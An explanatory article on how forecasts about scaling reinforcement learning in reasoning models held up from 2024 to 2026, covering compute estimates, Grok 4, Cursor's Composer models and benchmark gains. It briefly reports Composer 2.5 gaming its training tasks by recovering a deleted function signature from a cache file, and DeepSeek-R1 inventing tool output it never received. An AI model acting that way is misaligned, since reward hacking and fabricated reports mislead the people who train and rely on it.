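# How forecasts about scaling reinforcement learning in reasoning models fared, 2024–2026

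## How reasoning models are trained and what the forecasts were about

A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, through reinforcement learning (RL), to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI introduced the first prominent one, o1, on 12 September 2024, and people soon disagreed about how much more RL would improve these models. Some expected that using much more computing power ("compute") for this training would bring fast and lasting gains. Others expected the gains to run out once the training was no longer cheap, or thought that RL only brings out abilities a model already has.

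Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, made the optimistic case in a January 2025 essay. He wrote that developers were still spending little on reinforcement learning (RL), that going from $0.1 million to $1 million was "enough to get huge gains", and that companies were working to raise spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. Matthew Barnett, writing in early 2025 for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, likewise expected "much better results soon" as RL budgets grew tenfold a few more times. The philosopher Toby Ord was less optimistic in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, published in October 2025. He allowed that one more tenfold increase might bring another jump in reasoning ability, but thought cheap scaling would end there.

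### Pretraining, then reinforcement learning

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer runs an enormous body of text through a neural network that predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to give the token that actually came next a higher probability. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, which has published far more about its methods than most leading developers, pretrained its model DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. Pretraining produces a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge, including mathematics, but does not consistently work through problems.

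In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own attempts at problems. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the procedure. For each mathematics problem, the model writes 16 attempts, choosing each token with some randomness so that the attempts differ. Each attempt ends with a final answer in a fixed format. A program compares that answer with the correct one and gives the attempt a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The attempt can also earn a second reward for correct formatting. For a programming problem, the program runs the model's code against a set of tests. Rewards that a program can compute in this way are known as verifiable rewards.

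The training algorithm then grades each attempt against the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm changes the parameters so that the tokens in the correct attempts become somewhat more probable and those in the wrong attempts somewhat less. To keep the change small, it limits how much credit it gives for shifting probabilities in one update and penalizes drift away from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek did this with 32 problems at a time, or 512 attempts per step, for 10,400 steps, a total of more than five million attempts. Over the run, the model's accuracy on a hard high-school mathematics exam rose from 15.6%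 to 77.9%.

If only one attempt in 16 is correct, the formula gives it an advantage of about +3.9, so a rare success has a large effect on the model's training. If all 16 are wrong or all 16 are right, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This kind of training therefore needs problems that the model already solves some of the time. This is one reason some researchers make the elicitation claim, which is that RL makes a model use abilities its base model already has and adds none.

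This reward does not depend on the length of an attempt, but attempts grew longer during training. This is probably because, on a hard problem, an attempt that rechecks a step, finds a mistake and tries another route is correct more often than one that goes straight to an answer. Such attempts are also longer, so favouring correct attempts means favouring long ones. DeepSeek's researchers saw average response length climb steadily into the thousands of tokens, and use of the word "wait" rise suddenly at one point in training. They also capped the length of an attempt, at 32,768 tokens at first and at 65,536 from step 8,200. Accuracy and length both jumped when they raised the cap. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of efforts to replicate the work, explains that an attempt that hits the cap never reaches a final answer and so earns no reward, however sound its reasoning up to that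 point.

Longer responses alone do not seem to improve accuracy. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) rewarded a small image-and-text model directly for longer responses. The responses became much longer, but accuracy barely changed. *Rank-R1* (2025) used RL to train models to rank search results, and found that rewards rose while responses stayed about as long as before. The paper suggests that the task was too simple to call for long reasoning, and that the starting models, which had been trained to follow instructions, already reasoned well enough. Both experiments were far smaller than anything at OpenAI or DeepSeek, but they fit the explanation above that the chain of thought grows where extra steps make a correct answer more likely.

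A developer can therefore use compute for both RL and inference. RL compute is what the RL stage uses, including the generation of all those attempts, and the developer pays for it once per model. Inference compute is what the finished model uses to answer questions. The developer pays for it each time a user asks one, and it rises with the length of the chain of thought.

### The two charts in the o1 announcement

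OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, contained two charts that much of the later argument referred back to. Both plot o1's accuracy on the same exam, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against the compute o1 used to think during the test. In each, accuracy rises along a fairly straight line. OpenAI wrote that performance "smoothly improves" with both kinds of compute.

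The exam was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a set of 15 problems for the strongest high-school students in the United States. Every answer is a whole number, so a program can check it. On the 2024 exams, o1 scored 74% and GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, scored 12%. These scores are pass@1, the share of problems a model gets right with a single attempt at each. More generally, pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Taking a vote among 64 attempts at each problem raised o1's score to 83%. This differs from pass@64 because a vote can go to a wrong answer even when some of the attempts are right.

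The horizontal axes of both charts are logarithmic. On such an axis equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 10 is as wide as the step from 10 to 100. A straight line then means

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

where b is the number of percentage points that each tenfold increase brings. Take b to be 15, purely for illustration. Going from 30% to 45% takes compute from 1 unit to 10, going from 45% to 60% takes it to 100, and going from 60% to 75% takes it to 1,000. The gain is the same each time, but the extra compute is 9 units, then 90, then 900. Each equal gain costs ten times more than the last. On an ordinary axis the same points would form a curve that climbs steeply and then flattens.

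The same two charts prompted both hopes and doubts. *o1 a technical primer*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, treated the right-hand chart as a new scaling law, a dependable way to turn compute into better decisions, and concluded that one of the last hard barriers to artificial general intelligence had gone. Ord looked at the cost of continuing, and noted that the line for RL compute was only about half as steep as the one for inference compute. Both readings are consistent with the data, and much of the disagreement was about how many inexpensive tenfold increases in compute remained. Increasing spending from $0.1 million to $1 million, Amodei's example, adds only $0.9 million. Three more tenfold increases bring spending to $1 billion, and the last of them alone adds $900 million.

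The charts also have limits as a basis for forecasts. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, so the absolute amounts are unknown, though Ord could tell that each chart covers about a hundredfold range. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the lines must bend eventually, and Ord takes the straight stretch to be the middle of an S-shaped curve. The charts cover only one exam in one subject, where a program can check every answer.

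### Units and yardsticks

Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic operation on two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. By a common rule of thumb, training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so training on 14.8 trillion tokens works out to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's figure of 3 × 10²⁴. Some developers instead report GPU-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, one Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour.

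AIME stops being informative once models get nearly everything right, so forecasters have relied on two broader measures. One is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on each task, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours. The 50% is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length. GPT-5,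 OpenAI's model of August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The time horizon has limits that bear on the forecasts. Its tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check whether they succeeded, which is also where RL is easiest to apply. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November 2026 update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed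 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models on a single scale by combining their results on many benchmarks, or standard tests. It applies the approach of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which borrows from the statistics of school exams, where students may sit different papers of different difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central equation:

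expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the slope determines how fast scores change around that point. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, the expected score is 25% for a model at 140 and 72% for one at 150. Only differences between models are meaningful. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. The ECI is calculated only from benchmark scores, so a rise in it is not, on its own, evidence that RL compute was the cause.

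### Inputs, responses and outcomes

The forecasts are hard to score because they were not all about the same kind of thing. Some concerned an input: how much compute developers would put into RL, and by when. Others concerned the response, meaning the gain from each further unit of compute, which is the slope of the line in the o1 charts. Many concerned an outcome, such as a benchmark score or a time horizon by a certain date. An outcome forecast usually depends on assumptions about both the input and the response, and these are often unstated.

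A case from 2025 shows why a forecast's assumptions about the amount of RL and about its effect should be checked separately. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) looked back in August at arguments for very fast progress that year that had seemed reasonably compelling. If they had been right, a great increase in RL might have produced a time horizon of 8 hours by then. RL increased about as expected, but the time horizon fell short of 8 hours, and Greenblatt judged that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps. The assumed effect of the RL increase is therefore the most natural place to look for the error.

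A forecast can come true even if the reasoning behind it is wrong. The post *metr time horizons now 10x year*, from early 2026, predicted that time horizons would probably return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizable fraction of compute spending. The prediction assumes that the fast growth came from multiplying a small RL budget, which nobody can keep doing once the budget is large. But a shortage of good training problems would also slow progress, and the prediction would then be correct for a different reason. The same problem applies to optimistic forecasts. Josh You of Epoch AI thought in 2025 that rapid growth in RL compute could bring dramatic improvements, but he conceded that most of the progress in reasoning models up to then might have come from better data or algorithms.

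## How much compute went into reinforcement learning

Two forecasts from early 2025 concerned spending on RL. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, Amodei wrote that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to reach hundreds of millions and billions. He gave no date for the larger sums, so this is closer to a report of what companies intended than to a forecast with a deadline. He also wrote that RL was cheap enough for several companies to make good reasoning models, but that this would soon stop being true as budgets rose.

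In May 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI wrote that if RL compute started near DeepSeek-R1's level and kept growing tenfold every three to five months, it would "probably converge with the overall frontier by 2026". The RL stage alone would then need as much compute as the largest complete training runs. After that, RL compute could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* later put the limit on this rapid growth at one to two years and attributed the claim to OpenAI and Anthropic. In the May article, the limit was Josh You's own conclusion, and he described people at both companies as confident that they could scale quickly.

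The largest training runs had used somewhat more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and Josh You put R1's RL stage at about 6 × 10²³. The gap is a factor of about 170, or 2.2 tenfold increases, which take 7 to 11 months at his growth rate. RL compute would therefore match those runs between December 2025 and April 2026. The largest runs were themselves growing fourfold a year, and allowing for this moves the range to between January and August 2026.

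### The evidence in May 2025

Josh You worked from four models, and for most of them he had to turn a partial disclosure into an estimate.

| Model | What the developer disclosed | Estimated RL compute | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | its training method | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | about 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | 140,000 H100-hours of RL | about 10²³ FLOP | under 1% |
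| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | 90 steps of 512 attempts | under 10²⁰ FLOP | under 0.01% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | ten times o1's training compute | none | unknown |

The growth rate was based on o3 alone. At o3's launch, OpenAI presented a chart that put its training compute at ten times o1's, but did not explain which kind of training the axis measured. Josh You inferred that it was RL, because the chart also included an early version of o1 that had a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and scored about 25% on AIME, which a model with so little pretraining would be very unlikely to reach. The full o1 was released four months before o3. Counting from the o1 preview in September 2024 makes the gap seven months and the growth rate lower.

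Josh You used R1 as a stand-in for o1 because the two had similar benchmark scores, though he thought o1 was probably larger. His R1 figure came from his colleague Ege Erdil, who estimated that the RL stage generated about 2 trillion tokens and cost about $1 million.

For Nemotron, Josh You assumed that the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed, which converts Nvidia's chip-hours into 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. For Phi-4-reasoning, he took an average of 10,000 tokens per attempt from the middle of a graph, for a total of 460 million tokens. At 6 FLOP per token for each of the model's 14 billion parameters, that comes to about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Both models scored well on benchmarks, but before RL they had trained on worked solutions from other reasoning models, R1 in Nvidia's case and OpenAI's o3-mini in Microsoft's. They therefore benefited from RL that DeepSeek and OpenAI had already done. He concluded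 that a reasoning model's benchmark scores are a poor guide to its RL compute.

### Why DeepSeek's share is 20% in one source and 3.75% in another

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives a much lower figure for DeepSeek, taken from DeepSeek's own paper. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with RL directly from the base model, used 100,000 GPU-hours for RL, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. The released R1 also went through supervised training and further RL, but the further RL would have to use more than four times the compute of R1-Zero's run to bring the share to 20%.

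The two figures also use different units, since the 3.75% is a share of chip time and Erdil's 20% is a share of FLOP. The 3.75% must refer to chip time because it implies about 2.67 million GPU-hours of pretraining, which would cost $5.3 million at the $2 an hour that Josh You used, close to the usual estimate of $6 million for DeepSeek-V3. Converting it to FLOP would widen the gap, because RL spends much of its time generating text, which gets fewer FLOP out of each chip-hour than pretraining does. Even at pretraining's efficiency, R1-Zero's RL would have used only about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

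Most of the difference probably comes from the number of tokens. Even if all of R1-Zero's roughly five million attempts had reached the length limit, the run would have generated about 210 billion tokens, roughly a tenth of Erdil's 2 trillion. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, and training on it takes 6. At that rate, Erdil's tokens do come to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, but 210 billion tokens come to about 6 × 10²², or 2% of pretraining. The 20% estimate is therefore probably several times too high.

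At $2 per GPU-hour, R1-Zero's RL cost about $200,000, between the two amounts in Amodei's example. This supports his guess that making R1 from V3 "was probably very cheap". Starting from 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP instead of 6 × 10²³ delays Josh You's date for convergence by only two to four months. R1-Zero's RL run was small enough that Khatri and colleagues used four times as many GPU-hours, on newer chips, for the experiments in a single paper.

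### What a tenfold increase costs

Whether a developer has enough compute to scale up RL tenfold depends on how much the RL stage already uses. If pretraining uses 1 unit of compute and RL uses a fraction r of that, training uses 1 + r units in total, and 1 + 10r after a tenfold increase in RL.

| RL as a share of pretraining | Total before | Total after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.09-fold |
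| 3.75% (R1-Zero) | 1.04 | 1.38 | 1.3-fold |
| 10% | 1.10 | 2.00 | 1.8-fold |
| 20% | 1.20 | 3.00 | 2.5-fold |
| 100% | 2.00 | 11.00 | 5.5-fold |

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives a rough example in which OpenAI spent about $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training, which is all the training after pretraining, including RL. Increasing post-training tenfold would have raised the total cost by $18 million, or 9%. If post-training had also cost $200 million, the same increase would have added $1.8 billion.

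Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, it can still grow much faster than fourfold for one more year if the developer holds pretraining constant. Suppose each stage uses 1 unit and the total then quadruples from 2 units to 8. If pretraining stays at 1 unit, RL can use 7, a sevenfold increase. A year later the total is 32 units and RL can use at most 31, or 4.4 times as much.

OpenAI may have done something similar with GPT-5. In a September 2025 article, Epoch AI wrote that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI also judged that post-training could not keep growing at its rate at the time for much more than a year. That places the limit around the end of 2026, somewhat later than Josh You had placed it.

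### Grok 4, July 2025

Two months after Josh You's forecast, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, became the first to claim that a leading model had used as much compute for RL as for pretraining. In its announcement, *Grok 4* (2025), the company said it had used its cluster of 200,000 GPUs for RL "at pretraining scale", with more than ten times the compute of its earlier work. It said it had also made training six times more compute-efficient and collected problems with checkable answers in many fields besides mathematics and programming. TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier, posting record benchmark scores* (2025) reported that xAI was the first in the industry to use equal compute for pretraining and RL.

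xAI's people were less consistent about what the tenfold increase referred to. According to Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, the comparison was with the RL compute of Grok 3, the company's previous model. But R&D World reported that Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder, claimed ten times more RL compute than any rival model. Both can be true only if Grok 3 had already matched the most heavily trained rival, and xAI had little public information with which to check that.

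If Grok 4's pretraining was about the size of Grok 3's, then Grok 3's RL stage used about 10% as much compute as its pretraining. Raising that to 100% for Grok 4 increased total training compute from 1.1 times the pretraining compute to 2 times, so xAI did ten times as much RL with less than twice the total compute. Another tenfold increase in RL would have raised the total to 11 times the pretraining compute, which is 5.5 times Grok 4's total.

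xAI published no absolute amounts. Epoch AI estimated that all of Grok 4's training took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, but warned that the company's statements were "often vague". Elsewhere Epoch AI put Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest training run it knew of. At the usual rate of about 10¹⁸ FLOP per H100-hour, however, 246 million hours come to only half of that. If RL took half of the $490 million, xAI spent about $245 million on it. This would be in the hundreds of millions that Amodei had described six months earlier.

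It is also unclear whether the two stages were equal in chip time or in FLOP. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that chips reach 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5–20% in RL. Their appendix gives an even lower range for RL. If Grok 4's chips ran at 25% of peak speed in pretraining and 5% in RL, equal chip time would mean that RL used a fifth as many FLOP as pretraining. RL would then have matched pretraining in money, which was Amodei's measure, but not in FLOP.

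### Cursor's Composer models

The other disclosures come from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor and trains its Composer models to write software. It builds them on existing base models, so its own training can fairly easily use more compute than the original pretraining did. For Composer 1.5, Cursor scaled RL up 20-fold on the same pretrained model, according to the summary in Plushcap's *Introducing Composer 1.5*. Digital Applied reported that post-training had by then used more compute than the base model's pretraining.

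Composer 2 followed in March 2026, built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further pretraining, mostly on code, followed by RL on realistic programming tasks. Tessl's *With Composer 2, Cursor targets longer coding tasks with lower pricing* reports that Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said roughly a quarter of the compute used for the final model went into the base. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports him saying that the base accounted for a quarter of the pretraining, a figure that might exclude RL.

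Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, was built on the same version of Kimi K2.5. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes 85% of the model's compute to "additional training and RL". If this share and Robinson's count the same things, Cursor's own contribution rose from 3 to 5.7 times the base model's compute, slightly less than doubling. But both shares appear to include the extra pretraining on code. They therefore show that Cursor used more compute than Moonshot had, but they don't show whether RL alone did.

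Composer 2.5 also illustrates a limit that Josh You had raised in May 2025, the supply of suitable problems. During RL, the model came to solve most of its training problems and had little left to learn from them. Cursor responded by choosing and creating harder tasks as training went on, and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. To make one, an AI agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it and pass the original tests. The model cheated on some of these tasks, in one case by recovering a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and Cursor needed monitoring tools to find such cases.

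Cursor and SpaceXAI are training their next, much larger model from scratch with ten times as much total compute. They have not said how much of it will go to RL, but the increase fits the arithmetic above. Once a company's own training makes up most of the total compute, another tenfold increase in that training makes the total nearly ten times larger.

### Research spending beyond the final run

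All these figures cover only the final training run, which produces the released model. Denain and Wu estimated what share of a company's research and development (R&D) compute spending goes to such runs. At OpenAI in 2024, it was 9.6% of about $5 billion. At two smaller Chinese developers, it was 22.6% of $141 million (MiniMax) and 12.3% of $216 million (Z.ai). The two Chinese totals come from the companies' stock-market filings, but the cost of the final runs is an estimate in every case. Without its video models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2% (90% confidence interval 6.4% to 23.5%). The rest of the three companies' R&D compute spending went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models they never released.

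Nobody has published how much of this other spending went to RL. It could be a lot, because developers may have to run many experiments in parallel to learn which problems and rewards work, as Epoch AI noted in the May 2025 article. If so, the compute used in a final RL run would greatly understate the compute used for RL as a whole. Spending on experiments also makes the limit in Josh You's forecast less strict, because a company that uses a tenth of its R&D compute for final runs could make one of them much larger by cutting back on experiments, though it would know less about whether the run would work.

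Amodei's figure of "billions" also depends on whether experiments count or only the final RL run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI was on course to spend about $9 billion on R&D compute in 2025. If experiments count, RL could plausibly have accounted for $1 billion of that. A single final RL run costing $1 billion would have been twice the estimated cost of training Grok 4 in total.

### Whether RL reached the limit on time

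At xAI, RL probably reached the scale of the largest training runs in July 2025, at least five months before the range of dates implied by Josh You's numbers. Assuming Grok 4's training took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total, RL used 2.5 × 10²⁶ if it took as many FLOP as pretraining, or about 0.8 × 10²⁶ if it took only a fifth as many. Both figures are close to the 10²⁶ FLOP he took as the frontier in May.

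Convergence came early mainly because xAI started higher than he had assumed. Grok 3 used a tenth of Grok 4's RL compute, or roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, which was already more than ten times his figure for R1. RL compute then grew tenfold in the five months between Grok 3's release in February and Grok 4's in July, about the rate he expected. All of this depends on xAI's loosely worded statements.

The available estimates do not establish how much compute OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used for reinforcement learning (RL). Epoch AI estimates, with low precision, that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4, which it labels speculative, is 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Both figures cover all training and do not separate out RL. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026), Josh You estimated that the largest language-model training runs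 were growing four- to fivefold a year, but noted that data on closed models had been limited since early 2025.

The second half of the forecast, that growth in RL compute would then slow to about fourfold a year, is therefore untested, though budgets make some slowdown very likely. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI in November 2026. A developer that already uses half of its training compute for RL cannot increase RL compute tenfold every few months if its budget grows at those rates. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, enough to pay for a billion-dollar RL run, but that total covers everything from research to serving customers.

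OpenAI has never published the absolute RL compute of o1 or o3, and any figure would depend on what is counted. Epoch AI, for example, considers it unsettled whether a smaller model's total should include the compute of a larger model that generated its training data.

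## What o3, DeepSeek-R1, Grok 4 and GPT-5 gained

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, three months after o1, and some of its researchers took the short interval as a sign that progress would stay fast. Noam Brown wrote, "We have every reason to believe this trajectory will continue." Jason Wei wrote that the three months showed "how fast progress will be in the new paradigm" of RL on chains of thought. He called this far faster than pretraining, which had produced a new model every one or two years. A third researcher, Nat McAleese, attributed o3's strength to "further scaling up reinforcement learning beyond o1".

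*o3 oh my*, a commentary that collected these statements, put the gap between o1 and o3 at four to five months rather than three, because OpenAI had safety-tested o1 before announcing it but announced o3 before that testing began. It also predicted that another jump of the same size would take substantially longer unless o3 itself sped up research. It argued that OpenAI had already spent more than $1,000 running o3 on some single tasks and could not multiply that spending many more times, and that the easy improvements were coming first because the method was new.

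Neither Brown nor Wei said how large the coming gains would be, but their claim can still be checked against how much the next models improved on their predecessors.

### Four pairs of models

The table uses Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) values that Epoch AI calculated from data of 1 September 2026, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Pair | ECI before | ECI after | Gain | Known or likely changes besides more RL |
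|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (26 Dec 2024) to R1 (20 Jan 2025) | 133.1 (128.6–135.6) | 139.7 (137.3–140.8) | 6.6 | supervised training, longer thinking |
| o1 (17 Dec 2024) to o3 (16 Apr 2025) | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) | 147.1 (145.3–148.5) | 4.4 | tools, longer thinking, perhaps the base model |
| Grok 3 (9 Apr 2025) to Grok 4 (9 Jul 2025) | 139.1 (136.4–140.3) | 146.9 (145.3–148.5) | 7.8 | tools, wider data, more efficient training |
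| o3 (16 Apr 2025) to GPT-5 (7 Aug 2025) | 147.1 (145.3–148.5) | 150 (fixed) | 2.9 | largely undisclosed |

The intervals in the first three pairs do not overlap, so those gains are very unlikely to be noise. In the last pair, GPT-5's value is fixed at 150, so all the uncertainty comes from o3's value, and the gain could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 4.7 points.

METR's time horizons provide a second measure for three of the pairs. The last column of the next table converts each ECI gain into a time-horizon gain, at roughly 5 ECI points per doubling. The figures for the DeepSeek models, o1 and o3 come from METR's June 2025 evaluation, and GPT-5's from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which lists the older estimates next to revised ones.

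| Pair | Time horizon before | Time horizon after | Measured increase | Increase expected from the ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 to R1 | 18 min (9–35) | 27 min (14–51) | 1.5-fold | 2.5-fold |
| o1 to o3 | 39 min (18–82) | 92 min (46–169) | 2.4-fold | 1.8-fold |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 92 min (46–169) | 138 min (68–281) | 1.5-fold | 1.5-fold |

These intervals are wide and overlap heavily, but the order of the models is more certain than they suggest. The intervals mostly reflect METR's choice of tasks, and the models in each pair attempted largely the same ones. METR's published estimates do not include Grok 3.

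### DeepSeek-R1, the cleanest comparison

DeepSeek released R1 only 25 days after V3 and trained it from the same base model, so more pretraining or fresher pretraining data cannot explain R1's 6.6-point gain. This is the only pair of models for which we can confidently rule out those explanations. The RL for R1-Zero cost only about $200,000, and a 6.6-point gain for around that sum fits Amodei's claim that the first million dollars of RL brings huge gains.

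Even comparing V3 with R1 does not isolate the effect of RL. DeepSeek had already fine-tuned V3 after pretraining, gave R1 supervised training as well as RL, and built R1 to think at length before answering. DeepSeek's March 2025 update to V3 is not a reasoning model, yet Epoch AI puts it at 137.1 (134.0–138.7), 60% of the way from the original V3 to R1. DeepSeek may have used lessons or data from R1 in the update, so its score does not show what V3 could have reached without any RL. But it suggests that a good part of R1's lead did not depend on a long chain of thought.

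R1's gains over V3 varied widely between tests. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) cites DeepSeek's own figures, in which R1 beat V3 by 30 percentage points on LiveCodeBench and 38 on Codeforces, both tests of competitive programming. R1 led by only 7 points on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix reported problems in real software, and by 3 on Aider Polyglot, a code-editing test.

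METR then tested R1 as an agent, using a program that let it run commands on a computer, see the results and try again. On 76 tasks, R1's time horizon was slightly over 35 minutes and V3's slightly under 33. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, R1 did about as well as a human expert at the 28th percentile when each had 16 hours per task. R1 was level with V3 and GPT-4o and well below o1, which matched R1's 16-hour result in about one hour. METR called it surprising that a chain of thought helped so little.

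In June 2025, METR repeated the comparison with a different mix of tasks, including very short ones, and found the larger difference in the table above, 18 minutes for V3 and 27 for R1. Most of that difference disappears at an 80% success rate, where the task lengths were 3.9 minutes for V3 and 4.3 for R1.

METR's notes on R1's failures suggest why it did poorly on agent tasks. The model sometimes made up the output of a tool it had never called. Asked for exactly one command, it sometimes gave none or several, and when its code failed, it kept patching the same code when starting over would have been better. METR suspected that some basic training for agent work would help a lot, and found that less than a week of adjusting its own setup noticeably improved R1's results. R1's poor results therefore count against the assumption that RL on mathematics and programming problems will carry over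 to agent tasks without further work, but they are not strong evidence that RL cannot improve agents.

### The two versions of o3

OpenAI showed one version of o3 in December 2024 and released a different one in April 2025. The December version, now usually called o3-preview, scored 87.7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 78% for o1. On SWE-bench Verified, it scored 71.7% to o1's 48.9%. It solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on the first attempt, while the best earlier models had solved about 2%. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* called the model a major step change on reasoning tests.

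Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, which built FrontierMath, had published a median forecast of 25% on the benchmark by the end of 2025, with an 80% interval of 14% to 60%. The o3 preview reached that score a year early. According to *o3 oh my*, many people had thought only weeks before that such a score was at least a year away.

The ARC-AGI puzzles offer the best comparison of the two versions, because ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, tested both. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that the preview scored 75.7% in one configuration and 87.5% in another that used 172 times as much compute and made 1,024 attempts at every puzzle. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released o3 scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting it returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles, too few for a reliable score. On ARC-AGI-2,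 a harder successor, the low and medium settings both scored under 3%.

OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview, with less compute per question and extra tuning for chat and other products. Unlike the preview, it accepted images. OpenAI had trained the preview on three-quarters of ARC's public training puzzles, a few hundred examples, but did not train the released model on them directly. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each change contributed to the lower score. The drop still matters for the forecasts because Brown and Wei were extrapolating from a system that cost far more to run than the one customers got. The ECI value of 147.1 is for the April release.

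OpenAI (2025) wrote in *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* that it had increased both training compute and thinking during use by another order of magnitude and still saw clear gains. Because both increased, the 4.4-point gain cannot be credited to RL training alone. OpenAI had also used RL to teach o3 when and how to use tools such as web search and a Python interpreter. o3 scored 98.4% on the 2025 AIME with Python, but OpenAI warned against comparing such scores with those of models that had no tools.

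It is unknown whether o1 and o3 share a base model. ARC Prize's bill for the smaller preview run was $2,012 for 33 million tokens, or about $61 per million, very close to o1's price of $60. This is only weak evidence that the models are the same size, because OpenAI can set prices without regard to size and the released o3 was a different model from the preview.

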